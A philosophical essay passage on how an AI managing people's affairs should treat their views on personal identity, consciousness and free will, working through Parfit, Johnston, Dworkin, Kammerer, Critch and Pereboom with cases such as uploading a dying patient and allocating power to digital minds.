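The philosopher Mark Johnston agreed that people's existence doesn't depend on souls, but he thought this gave people no reason to change what they care about. Bělohrad explains the argument of Johnston's "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997) in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* (2014). Johnston calls the existence of a soul a superlative further fact, because it would add something to the world beyond bodies, brains and what goes on in them. The existence of a particular person is only an ordinary further fact, because it differs from the existence of a body but bodies and brains are enough to make it true.

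People care about their friends, families and own futures as ends in themselves. Johnston thinks each of these concerns is reasonable unless someone gives a particular reason to doubt it. Nobody checks whether their friends have souls before becoming attached to them, so discovering that friends have no souls would be no reason to stop caring about them.

Johnston imagines a machine that makes replicas of astronauts for a mission with no return. The machine leaves each original slightly confused and forgetful, so the replica is psychologically closer to the astronaut who stepped in than the original is. Johnston would still want his replica to go on the mission instead of himself, and he thinks Parfit's view implies the opposite preference. Likewise, someone who sent their friend into space and kept the replica because its memory was better would not have understood friendship. Parfit has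 a possible reply, since his later essay allows that having enough of the same brain may also be part of what matters.

They disagree mainly about facts that consist in other facts. Parfit argues from below that if being the same person just consists in certain physical and psychological connections, we should ask whether those connections matter in themselves. He applies this to a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace a hundredth of the brain at a time over a hundred operations, or remove the whole brain and then insert all the new parts. The new cells are the same either way. On a theory that ties identity to the brain, the patient survives the gradual replacement and dies in the other operation. But nobody would care about the order of removing and inserting for its own sake, so Parfit concludes that the patient shouldn't care about this kind of death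 either.

Johnston argues from above that the order matters because it decides whether the patient survives, even if it has no importance of its own. He also objects that, if physicalism is true, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters, because everything consists in the behaviour of particles and no particle matters in itself.

Parfit answers this in "The Unimportance of Identity" by limiting his argument to cases where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual. Someone who knew every fact about a patient's physical and psychological continuity, and understood the word "person", could work out everything about the patient's survival, but someone who knew only how the particles moved could not work out everything about the patient in this way. So Parfit can say that identity doesn't matter without saying the same of pain or love. He thinks that caring whether the word "me" applies,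 once everything else is known, means treating language as more important than reality.

*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* agrees with Johnston on this point. In 2010, Johnston replied that thinking about the concept of a person isn't enough to discover that people consist of bodies and experiences. Parfit had rejected souls partly for lack of evidence, and had said that good evidence of reincarnation would support them. If his theory depends on evidence, the link between continuity and identity isn't purely conceptual. The article instead defends Parfit's conclusion with a Buddhist view that persons are useful fictions. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk, 2022) points out that people readily argue from above elsewhere. If scientists found that pain was the firing of one type of nerve fibre and that a slightly thicker type didn't produce it, the thickness would start to matter.

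Suppose Marta's AI establishes that there are no souls. On Johnston's account, this reveals nothing wrong with her fear of being replaced by a copy, because the fear never rested on a belief in souls. Parfit holds that the fear rests at least partly on an illusion that her identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact.

### Survival that depends on attitudes

According to Kowalczyk, Johnston also thought that people partly determine whether they survive teletransportation. *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, which discusses his later book, explains his comparison with colour. In his view, the future interests that someone treats as their own help determine whether they persist, much as people's visual responses help determine that a surface is red.

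David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller defend a view of this kind, called conventionalism, in *How to Be a Conventional Person* (2004). They hold that conventions partly constitute persons, so a person exists only if the relevant conventions do. These include practices such as planning for a future, anticipating it and regretting a past. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* notes that different practices would have resulted in different persons. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's later overview, *Conativism about Personal Identity*, distinguishes versions on which the community's attitudes count from versions on which each person's own attitudes do.

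On a private version of this view, each person's own attitudes determine whether they survive, so Marta and her brother could go through the same scanner with different results. He looks forward to waking up as an emulation and saves money for it to spend, while she thinks of her emulation as a stranger who will inherit her memories. He would survive and she would not. Neither would be mistaken about identity, so her AI would have nothing to correct.

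She could still be wrong about herself, because on this view her habits of anticipating and planning are what count, and they may not match the theory she states. If she says that copying is death but keeps wondering what the emulation's first morning will feel like, she may already be treating the emulation as herself. Her attitudes may also rest on ordinary errors, such as her belief that emulations lose ten years of memories.

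Conventionalism has an odd consequence for persuasion. If an AI talked Marta into looking forward to life as an emulation, it would make the scan survivable for her, so a bad argument might save her life. Marta also doesn't identify with the emulation before the scan, but the emulation identifies with her afterwards. A conventionalist has to explain whose attitude decides whether she survives, or accept that the answer depends on who is asking.

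The philosopher Trenton Merricks makes a more basic objection in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*. He asks who "honestly fears death by paradigm shift", meaning that no one thinks they could die because people's concepts changed. The objection is most damaging to the public versions of conventionalism, on which Marta's survival could depend on what her neighbours believe. In any case, a designer who keeps Marta's view on the grounds that conventionalism is true is still taking a side, because many philosophers reject that theory of identity.

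### Fear of death among Tibetan monastics

Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that after changing his view of identity, he cared less about the rest of his life and about his death. Buddhist teachers have long predicted something similar for people who give up belief in a lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

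In one set of surveys, 520 people reported how similar they expected their selves in a week, a year and five years to be to their present selves, and whether they had a core self that never changes. A larger group of nearly 1,600 answered questions about death, including four about fear of the self's destruction. Some participants also imagined having six months to live and one dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, whose life it would extend by anything from a month or less to more than five years.

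| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine whatever the stranger would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

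The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, yet they feared its destruction most and were least willing to give up the medicine. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They had asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer the fear questions as a good Buddhist should, and those answers averaged only 2.23. The monastics' total scores across all 31 questions were close to those of most other groups, so they did not fear death more in every respect. They believed in an afterlife about as strongly as other religious participants, so a lack of that belief doesn't explain the result.

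Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics had changed their doctrine but not their sense of themselves. When people remember a first kiss or picture next year, they feel that the same person was or will be there, whatever they believe about selves. Buddhist philosophers hold that argument can remove a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, but that only long meditation can remove the innate one, and none of the participants were long-term meditators. If the doctrine had removed the monastics' confidence in a soul that outlives the body but left their everyday sense of self intact, they may even have had more to fear than the Hindus and Christians.

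The study doesn't show that denying the self causes fear. Monastics differ from the other groups in many ways besides doctrine, people who fear death might be more likely to enter a monastery, and the researchers studied only one Buddhist tradition. The medicine was also imaginary. Nichols and colleagues cite other experiments which found that beliefs about whether the self persists affect charitable giving and judgments about punishment. So preferences sometimes follow beliefs about identity, but fear of death apparently doesn't have to.

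This is a problem for an AI that looks for dependent preferences by asking people. Almost all the monastics (95%) said that they coped with the thought of death by remembering that no self stays the same. An AI that believed them would expect them to fear death less than people who believe in a lasting self. The result also somewhat supports Johnston's claim that ordinary self-concern doesn't rest on metaphysics. But Parfit could accept the result too, because he thought people could be intellectually convinced of a view and still feel as if it were false. He would say that the monastics' fear had no good basis.

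### Whether to upload Marta

Suppose Marta has put her AI in charge of her medical care and told it to do what she would want if she fully understood her situation. Her illness has since left her unconscious, though she may wake for a few hours in the coming weeks. When she last talked about copying, she said it is death.

If the AI corrects Marta's view, it books the scan if the psychological view is true, but not if the biological view is. If it adopts Parfit's position and the Moderate Claim, it books the scan even if the emulation would not be Marta, because Relation R would hold between them. If it adopts private conventionalism, it has to study her attitudes, and it probably does not intervene.

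On Parfit's view, Marta's AI could stop asking whether the emulation would be Marta, but it would still need to know whether the emulation would feel anything, which is not a question about words. Parfit imagines studying an alien creature that wriggles after an injury, and asks whether it is in great pain or is like a machine that feels nothing. He finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs.

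The AI also has to predict how Marta would feel with the corrected belief. If it changes only that belief in its model of her, it will predict that she wants the scan. The Tibetan study suggests that the real Marta might accept every step of Parfit's argument and still dread the scanner. The AI would then have to decide whether her dread was left over from the old belief, in which case it should discount it, or reflected something she cares about regardless of her theory of personal identity.

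If the AI keeps Marta's view, it won't scan her, but it might find another treatment she could accept. Many people who think that copying is death also think that a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks. If she is one of them, and if surgeons could replace her brain cells a few at a time with artificial ones, the AI could offer her a long life without contradicting her beliefs. It would first need to know whether by "copying is death" she means that the sudden break would kill her or that no computer could ever be her.

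An AI that leaves the question open would wait for Marta to wake and ask her. It could also arrange for the clinic to preserve her brain when she dies and scan it then. She would keep her remaining months, which is what she wants if the biological view is true, and she would have a chance of surviving if the psychological view is true. This plan also has risks, because the illness may damage her brain in the meantime, and she may object to the existence of an emulation that thinks it is her.

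### A contented patient and her directive

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and an AI manages her care.

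Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so he would rely on the view she held when she could. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, because she ties patients' interests to their present capacities. She considers it "nonsense" to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. Her approach would give weight to Margo's enjoyment of her life but not to the reasons behind her directive.

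Other philosophers, such as Agnieszka Jaworska, have taken positions between these two. She agrees with Dworkin that a patient's former values can matter, but only once the patient can no longer value anything. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still say why something seems good to them and feel pride or shame about it, so she would be guided by their current values.

In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), Andrew Franklin-Hall asks of each value whether the person has revised it or merely lost it. People can revise a value only if they can still understand what they used to care about and why. If they can't, their earlier judgment remains theirs, even while they go on caring about simpler things.

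One of Franklin-Hall's examples is Mr. Amato, who has made friends in a care home but now walks around half-undressed and doesn't mind. He used to think that privacy was essential to a dignified life. Dresser would say this harms him only if it bothers him. Franklin-Hall thinks it matters whether Mr. Amato can still grasp why he valued privacy. If he can't, the staff have reason to close his door and help him dress, but no reason to stop the group activities he enjoys. Franklin-Hall avoids life-and-death cases because they force an all-or-nothing choice and raise other moral questions. His approach would make Margo's former values part of her interests, but it wouldn't settle whether she should get the antibiotics.

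This debate is mostly about values, but a directive can also depend on a view of personal identity. Suppose Margo gave this reason for hers: "By then I will be gone, and I don't want my body kept going without me." If the AI decides the biological view is true, it will conclude that she was wrong, since the patient who enjoys her sandwiches is Margo. But it can't tell from this alone what she would have wanted had she known. She might have chosen treatment, because the pleasures would be hers, or refused it even more firmly, because her own life would end like this.

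If the AI decides instead that the psychological view is true and that too few connections remain, it will conclude that Margo was right and the patient is someone else. But this undermines her directive, because people can't normally refuse antibiotics on behalf of a contented stranger. The directive has its clearest authority if Margo was wrong and the patient is still her.

The AI could try to avoid the all-or-nothing question by adopting Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view in *Surviving, to some degree* (2020) that being the same person comes in degrees. The directive might then have more authority early in the illness than late. Bělohrad points out that saying Margo should have cared about the patient simply because it would be her assumes an answer to the question that people signing such directives are asking. He thinks Johnston's trust in ordinary concern is not enough here, because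 ordinary concern gives no clear guidance once people doubt whether the person they are concerned about is still there.

Keeping the person's view is also harder than it was with Marta, because the AI has to decide which person's view to keep. If it keeps the view in the directive, it withholds the antibiotics. If it looks to the patient instead, it finds no theory of identity to keep, but she seems to want to go on as she is. Idealizing the patient doesn't avoid this choice. An advisor with perfect memory and reasoning would be much more like the woman who signed the directive than like the patient, and so might make the same decision the signer did. But the advisor would also remember enjoying life with dementia. The woman who signed didn't know about that enjoyment, so the advisor might think she had been wrong to fear dementia.

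An AI that leaves the question open would probably give the antibiotics, monitor whether Margo still enjoys her life, and talk to her family before the next infection. If Dworkin is right, this is not neutral, because each extra month makes her life as a whole worse by her own standards.

### Which mistakes are permanent

| Decision | What is lost if it is wrong | Whether anyone can put it right |
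|---|---|---|
| Upload Marta | Her remaining months, ended in a way she had refused | No, and nobody would find out |
| Leave Marta as she is | A much longer life | Yes, until her brain can no longer be scanned |
| Withhold Margo's antibiotics | Years that a contented patient would have enjoyed | No |
| Treat Margo | The ending she wanted for her life | Partly, because the AI can refuse the next treatment |

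Following the person's stated view is the cautious choice for Marta, because she can still be scanned next month, but for Margo it is irreversible. An AI that always kept people's views would therefore risk a permanent mistake sooner with Margo.

If a designer told the AI to risk whichever mistake it could still correct, it would wait with Marta and treat Margo. Waiting only postpones the decision about Marta, and the rule stops helping on the last day the clinic could scan her. The AI would treat Margo because refusing life-saving treatment is always the irreversible option. For the same reason, it would never follow a directive like hers, even one from someone who had understood dementia well and had made no mistake about identity.

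## Consciousness and which beings count

An AI with a mistaken view of consciousness could ignore someone altogether, whereas one with a mistaken view of personal identity would still be trying to serve Marta, though it might do so badly. If Alfred's robot dog can feel pain, its pain matters even if Alfred stops caring about it. The AI has to consider only what Alfred wants if the dog feels nothing.

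Andrew Y. Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go well or badly. If so, an AI needs a theory of consciousness to tell which beings have interests before it can weigh those interests. One objection is that favouring conscious beings is a prejudice, like favouring one's own species. Lee's *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022) replies that some nonhuman animals clearly have interests, while nothing unconscious clearly does.

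Extrapolating only what humans want, as coherent extrapolated volition does, doesn't avoid the problem. Cows and digital minds would then count only as far as people cared about them, but many people want less suffering wherever it occurs, and an AI can't give them that without knowing which beings suffer. Deference doesn't help much either. A robot dog can't speak for itself, as Marta can about the scan, and people who think that a digital mind feels nothing will dismiss its complaints as mere output.

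### If experience does not exist

The philosopher François Kammerer, an illusionist about consciousness, asks what it would mean for ethics if experience as people usually conceive of it didn't exist. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, he imagines a man named Piotr who wakes every night in the worst pain possible. For an hour he can't move or speak. Then he falls asleep, and by morning he has forgotten everything, with no effect on his character or behaviour. Nearly everyone thinks this hour is bad because of how it feels. An illusionist thinks nobody has ever had a feeling of this kind, but can agree that one would be bad, just as people who don't believe in dragons can agree that a dragon would be frightening.

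Nihilism is one of three positions Kammerer says an illusionist could take. A nihilist holds that only experience could make anything good or bad, and that because there is no experience, nothing is good or bad. An AI that corrected people's views to this one would find no reason to help anyone. The philosopher Galen Strawson objected to Daniel Dennett's illusionism because it implied that no one had ever really suffered. He hoped it would never convince a technologist with great power over people's lives.

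A moderate says that experience would matter if it existed, but that other things matter too. On this view, pain can still be bad as a brain state, though probably less bad than people think. It could be as bad as they think only if the brain state happened to be exactly as bad as the missing feeling would have been, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A conservative says that the feeling was never what made pain bad, so pain is no less bad if the feeling doesn't exist. Kammerer leans towards the moderate position.

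The moderate position may affect an AI's decisions less than it seems, because the AI only has to compare outcomes. Kammerer points out that someone who valued only experiences could scale all their values down and keep the same order. If a toothache falls from −10 to −5 and a migraine from −20 to −10, the AI still treats the migraine first. The scaling does change decisions for people who also value other things. Someone who would give up a forest worth 8 to prevent a toothache at −10 would keep the forest if the toothache counted as only −5.

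### Moving concern to desires

If the badness of pain doesn't come from a feeling, an illusionist has to explain why pain is bad. Kammerer thinks the most promising answer is that people in pain dislike their condition and want it to stop. An AI could remap concern about suffering to these attitudes, which an illusionist can accept as ordinary brain states.

People may care about pain without having a theory of it. Kammerer quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser on spraining an ankle during a soccer game. Muehlhauser noticed nothing for five seconds, then felt a rush of pain and hoped that nothing like it, whatever it was, ever happened to fish. This hope seems compatible with illusionism, because it concerns whatever was going on in him after those five seconds. But Muehlhauser offers it only as an intuition, and an AI would still have to work out what in a fish would be sufficiently like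 what went on in him.

Kammerer doubts that dislike, understood as a mere brain state, is what people find bad about Piotr's nights. He imagines another man, Andrei, whose brain and body do exactly what Piotr's do every night, including whatever makes up Piotr's dislike of his condition and his wish for it to end. But Andrei feels bliss. If the functional state of dislike made pain bad, Andrei's nights would be as bad as Piotr's, and hardly anyone would say they are. An illusionist could reply that people can't stop believing in feelings, and that this belief distorts their judgment of the example. Kammerer thinks this is the best defence of the conservative position, but he isn't sure that the intuition about Andrei disappears even when someone is most convinced of illusionism.

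Shifting moral concern to desires would also make more things count. Surgeons use painkillers to prevent conscious pain and don't worry much about pain signals the patient never notices. If pain is bad because something in the patient is trying to end it, those signals may be bad too. Kammerer accepts that conscious and unconscious pain would then differ less in importance, as would creatures that feel and things that don't. An illusionist could say that the desires people are aware of matter more, but would need to explain why.

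Desires may not be a safer basis for ethics than feelings. People's desires seem important to them partly because of how hunger, longing and fear feel. An argument that undermines the importance of pain by denying that the feeling exists could also undermine the importance of desires.

### Geoffrey Lee on the importance of consciousness

Even if consciousness exists, it may not mark the boundary people think it does. Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, asks what follows if reductive materialism is true and consciousness is a complex physical or functional property. People couldn't discover the nature of such a property by attending to their own experience, just as they can't discover moving particles by feeling warm. Lee holds that the importance of a complex property depends on its nature and physical setting, so someone who knew what consciousness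 consists of would be better placed to judge its importance than someone who merely had it.

Lee imagines a brilliant alien scientist who isn't conscious but knows exactly how human beings work. In his example, human consciousness turns out to involve brain cells firing in step forty times a second, which combines information from different parts of the brain. The scientist also studies creatures that have no brain cells, combine information in some other way, and aren't conscious because they lack the firing. Lee doubts that the scientist would see anything in the firing that made humans special and the creatures not. He concludes that materialists have reason to accept what he calls deflationary pluralism, the view that an unconscious being could have states just as significant as conscious ones.

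A milder version concerns where people draw the boundary of consciousness. Suppose lobsters only just count as conscious, and another community uses the word "conscious" slightly more narrowly, so that lobsters don't count. Both communities believe it is wrong to boil animals alive if they consciously feel pain, but only one spares lobsters. Intuitively, the other community has missed something important. Lee expects most materialists to admit, on reflection, that a property so similar to consciousness could hardly matter much less than consciousness does.

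Lee treats consciousness as Parfit treated identity, although Parfit himself refused to extend this treatment to pain. The philosopher John Hawthorne has objected to this kind of reasoning. An outside observer might find a complicated relation almost the same as truth, call it truth\*, and see nothing special about truth itself. But a man who fears that his hair is on fire cares whether this is true, not whether it is true\*. Hawthorne concludes that people can properly appreciate the importance of some things only from the inside. Lee replies that it is hard to see how people could learn a property's importance from the inside when they can't learn its nature that way.

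Lee argues in detail only that consciousness has no special place in explaining the world, and he sketches the moral case. People think real pain matters more than an unconscious imitation because the two seem completely different in nature, so if the difference were small, they would have less reason to think this. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on that reason. But others might say that pain matters because of what it is like for whoever has it, and a scientist who has never felt anything seems a poor judge of that. Dualists can also ignore the argument, since they hold that consciousness is a basic part of the world. But if an AI corrects people's views to materialism, finding out which beings are conscious might not settle which beings count.

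### Extending a preference to every physical system

Wei Dai raised a more immediate difficulty with Armstrong's synthesis of preferences: someone who values good experiences can't rank all possible worlds without knowing which physical systems have them. Clear examples of conscious beings don't settle whether a data centre has experiences, just as they didn't settle the question for Doggo.

Wei Dai suggested studying how people extend concepts such as "good experience" when they do philosophy, and then teaching an AI to do the same. This would be a good solution if it worked, but the AI would have to learn a skill that philosophers can't describe and that hasn't yet led them to agree about consciousness.

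Another reply is that there is no fact about what Wei Dai wants beyond the best model an AI can make of someone who wishes to be modelled well. This removes the worry that the AI will miss Wei Dai's true preference, but the AI would still need a way to choose between two models that fit everything Wei Dai has ever said when only one of them treats the data centre as full of happy minds.

### What people mean by "consciousness"

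So far the argument has assumed that people who value consciousness value the same thing. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes conversations about consciousness that he had between 2008 and 2018 with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He asked them whether they were conscious and how they could tell. If they answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the process in enough detail that he could, in principle, check whether another mind had it. Most of these conversations lasted one to three hours.

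From the roughly thirty conversations he remembered, Critch lists 17 different answers, none of which more than about three people gave. They include:

- examining one's own thoughts (about three people)
- a sense of purpose in life (about three)
- pleasure and pain (about two)
- knowing where one's body and limbs are (about two)
- being awake (about two)
- feeling that words and mental images have meaning (about two)
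- the sense of balance (one).

Nearly everyone said they valued the thing they had described, and more than 80% seemed surprised by what others had said. Critch concludes that people use the word "consciousness" for whichever inner experiences they value for their own sake. He calls the result a conflationary alliance, in which people with different values can all agree that conscious beings deserve protection, as long as they don't specify what they mean by "conscious".

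If Critch is right, people mean different things by "consciousness", so an AI can't correct a single shared view of it. Suppose the AI persuades someone that functionalism is true and that digital minds are conscious. If the person meant pleasure and pain, they may start to care about digital minds. If they meant knowing where their limbs are, they might care about a warehouse robot but not about a mind with no body. If they meant examining one's own thoughts, their view might exclude newborn babies, which they would probably not accept. The AI would have to replace the word with these narrower descriptions, as in Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, and ask which of them the person cares about.

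The interviews are weak evidence for this. Critch took few notes, reported the answers from memory, and didn't choose a representative group. His method may also have produced much of the variety. He ruled out "awareness" and "experience", the plainest words for something people might share, and then asked people to explain how it works, which nobody can do. Thirty people asked how gravity works might also give many different answers while meaning the same thing by "gravity". Schwitzgebel, in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, argues that people all know what consciousness is from examples, even though they can't define it. When Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to define consciousness in their own words, 89% described it as something receptive, such as perceiving or knowing. That is more agreement than Critch found, but the description is very broad, and people who share it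 might still value different things.

### What the public believes about AI

Public opinion on whether AI is conscious depends a good deal on the question. TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT* reports research from University College London and the University of Waterloo in which 67% of 300 people thought that ChatGPT had at least some degree of consciousness. The Sentience Institute surveyed 3,500 people in the United States in three waves between 2021 and 2023, and according to BroBible, about a fifth believed that some AI was already sentient. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since saying a chatbot is slightly conscious is a weaker claim than calling it sentient. Both results also date from when chatbots were new and much less capable, so opinion may be quite different now.

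Experts disagree too. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. That year, a group that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found no obvious technical barrier to building AI that would be conscious according to a wide range of mainstream theories. An AI that kept everyone's view would therefore serve large groups of people who disagree about whether the AI itself has interests.

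### An argument for switching off a pleading machine

In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (January 2026), the computer scientist Erik Bekkers and the philosopher Anna Ciaunica argue that it is permissible to switch off an AI however convincingly it begs people not to. They describe a world with one working power socket and two systems that need it. One is an AI that says it is conscious and afraid of death, and the other is an incubator for a premature baby, who can't say anything. Bekkers and Ciaunica would save the baby, and most people presumably would too.

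Their reason comes from a view they call Biological Idealism, which holds that reality is a single field whose basic nature is experiential. They reject the idea that matter comes first and produces minds, because they think nobody can explain how it would. They compare the field to an ocean. Lifeless objects are like ripples, and a conscious subject is like a whirlpool, which is made of the same water but keeps itself distinct from the rest. They argue that only living things keep themselves distinct in this way, through autopoiesis, the process by which an organism continually produces its own parts and boundary. A computer depends on parts that others made, and its only boundary is the one people choose to draw around it. They conclude that the chance of an AI being conscious is about zero, and that uploading a mind, as Marta's clinic offers to do, makes no sense.

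Bekkers and Ciaunica's main opponents are functionalists. Against them, they use an old comparison in which a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated storm is wet. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculation really is a calculation, and that a mind may be more like a calculation than a storm. The comparison can therefore persuade only those who already doubt functionalism. Another objection is that AI systems also grow, through training, and that data centres take in energy as animals take in food. Bekkers and Ciaunica respond that an embryo builds itself, whereas training adjusts numbers on hardware that stays the same and has no stake in whether the program survives.

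The weakest step in Bekkers and Ciaunica's argument is the one from idealism to biology. Someone could accept that reality is fundamentally experiential and still think that a well-organized computer forms a subject of its own. Bekkers and Ciaunica allow that an artificial system could qualify if it really produced itself, so their argument depends more on the claim about autopoiesis than on idealism. People can accept that claim without being idealists, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a similar link between consciousness and life. By contrast, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that experience can arise in many kinds of material. They think critics have focused too much on whether *humanlike* experience needs human biology.

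People can also save the baby without taking a side on any of this. Schwitzgebel and Pober's *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* argues that we should assume aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, since otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious. It also argues that we shouldn't assume the same of machines built to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. If an AI learned to plead by copying human writing, its pleading is poor evidence of fear even if functionalism is true.

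Bekkers and Ciaunica also reject the common argument that people should treat an AI as conscious in case it is. They argue that empathy and energy are limited, so whatever people give to an AI they take from living beings. This is a real loss, but how it compares with the risk of neglecting a conscious machine depends on how likely such a machine is. The chance is about zero if their theory is right, and a designer also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

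### Dividing power between people and digital minds

Suppose an AI has to divide a power station's output of 1,000 units a day among the 100 people and 10,000 digital minds that depend on it. Each person needs 5 units a day for food, water and heating, and each digital mind needs 0.1 to run, so together they need 1,500. All 100 people want the power to provide as many days of life as possible for beings that can feel, with anything left over going to comfort. But 70 of them think only living things can feel, while 30 are functionalists who think the digital minds can too.

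| Treatment | Units for people | Units for digital minds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everyone to functionalism | 0 | 1,000 | All the minds run, and the people die |
| Correct everyone to a biological view | 1,000 | 0 | The people live in comfort, and the minds stay off |
| Keep each person's view | 700 | 300 | All the people live, and 3,000 minds run |
| Leave the question open and meet the people's basic needs | 500 | 500 | All the people live, and each mind runs every other day |

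Under functionalism the digital minds get all the power, because one unit keeps a mind running for ten days but keeps a person alive for only a fifth of a day. This result also depends on the AI's assumptions that a day is worth as much to a digital mind as to a person, and that days of life matter more than deaths. If a mind can be stopped and restarted without harm, it only loses time when its power is cut, whereas a person dies. A functionalist who cared most about preventing deaths would divide the power equally between the two groups, as in the last row.

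The biological view implies that the digital minds aren't conscious, but that doesn't settle whether they count, because on Geoffrey Lee's argument they might have something just as important as consciousness. An AI that accepted both the view and the argument would treat the minds as if functionalism were true.

To keep each person's view, the AI lets each of the 100 people direct 10 units. The 30 functionalists send 300 units to the digital minds, and the other 70 send 700 to people. This is safe for the people only because functionalists are a minority. If there were 60 functionalists, people would get 400 units, enough for only 80 of the 100 to live. The procedure also gives the digital minds no share to direct, which assumes that they don't count. If every digital mind had an equal share and used it for digital minds, about 993 of the 1,000 units would go to them. The AI therefore has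 to decide who gets a share before it can use this procedure.

Leaving the question open is also hard. One way to do so is to act on a probability. If the AI took Chalmers's 25% as the chance that these minds can feel, a unit spent on them would provide an expected 2.5 days of life, compared with 0.2 days for a unit spent on people. The AI would therefore give the minds everything, just as it would if it were certain of functionalism. It would put the people first only if it thought the chance was below 2%.

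Meeting the people's basic needs and running the minds on alternate days avoids this. If the minds feel nothing, the people have lost only some comfort. If the minds do feel, each has lost half its running time, but none has died. This assumes that a mind survives being switched off, which someone might deny, depending on their theory of personal identity. Copying is a problem here too, as it would be in a long reflection. If the minds doubled their number to 20,000, each would run only one day in four unless the AI diverted more power from the people.

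## Free will and deserved punishment

Many people want wrongdoers to suffer, so their views about free will affect what they want to happen to someone whose interests clearly count. This differs from views about consciousness, which affect whose interests count.

Suppose Karl beat Ruth's brother to death during a robbery. The court asks Ruth what sentence she wants, and she tells her AI to work out what she would ask for if she understood everything relevant. Her own answer is 20 years. The first 12 would protect other people from Karl and deter other robbers. The last eight would do neither, because Karl will be too ill by then to hurt anyone and a sentence longer than 12 years wouldn't deter more robbers. Ruth wants those eight years because she thinks Karl deserves them. She believes he could have walked away and that nothing in his past determined his choice. If nobody has this kind of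 freedom, should the AI drop the last eight years?

### The case against desert

The philosopher Derk Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, argues that nobody deserves to suffer in the sense Ruth has in mind, which he calls basic desert. A person who deserved punishment in this sense would deserve it just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not punishing them did any good.

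Pereboom's main argument begins with Plum, who kills White out of self-interest. Just before Plum starts to think about what to do, a team of neuroscientists presses a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill. Plum often reasons selfishly anyway. He approves of the desire he acts on, has no irresistible urge, and would have decided differently if his reasons had been different. He therefore meets compatibilists' usual conditions for responsibility, yet many people think he doesn't deserve to be punished. Pereboom then changes the story in steps until ordinary causes have replaced the neuroscientists, and challenges compatibilists to say which step makes Plum responsible.

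Some compatibilists accept that Plum is responsible from the start. Others, such as John Martin Fischer, require that people act from reasoning that is their own, which rules out manipulation. Pereboom would ask why this matters, since Karl didn't choose the causes of his reasoning either. But someone who is sure that an ordinary murderer deserves punishment, and who can't find a relevant difference between any two steps, could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that Plum deserves it too.

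Pereboom and Caruso argue in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism* that chance would not give Karl the missing freedom, because if earlier events leave it open whether he attacks, nothing about him settles whether he does. Some libertarians say that the person settles it, as a cause distinct from any event. Pereboom and Caruso think this would be enough for basic desert but doesn't fit with modern physics. They don't rely on the well-known experiments in which brain activity precedes a conscious decision. In one, researchers predicted up to ten seconds ahead which hand people would use, but with only 60% accuracy. The early signal may also be an urge rather than a decision, so scanning Karl's brain wouldn't show whether he deserves the eight years.

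In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, Greene and Cohen (2004) expect neuroscience to weaken support for retributive punishment. They argue that the law can already accommodate whatever neuroscientists find, since courts ask whether defendants were rational, not whether their choices had causes. But they think people's sense of justice depends on belief in a stronger kind of free will, and that vivid examples from neuroscience will lead people to appreciate old arguments against that kind of free will. They recommend punishing only to bring about good consequences.

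Greene and Cohen's own example is Mr. Puppet, a criminal whom scientists designed by controlling his genes and upbringing. If he isn't responsible because other things caused his behaviour, nobody is. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) point out that their argument relies heavily on this case, because they seem to have no other way of showing that people implicitly reject compatibilism. An AI should also be careful with their forecast. If Ruth gave up the eight years after watching a film about brain scans, she might have finally understood an old argument, or the pictures might have swayed her.

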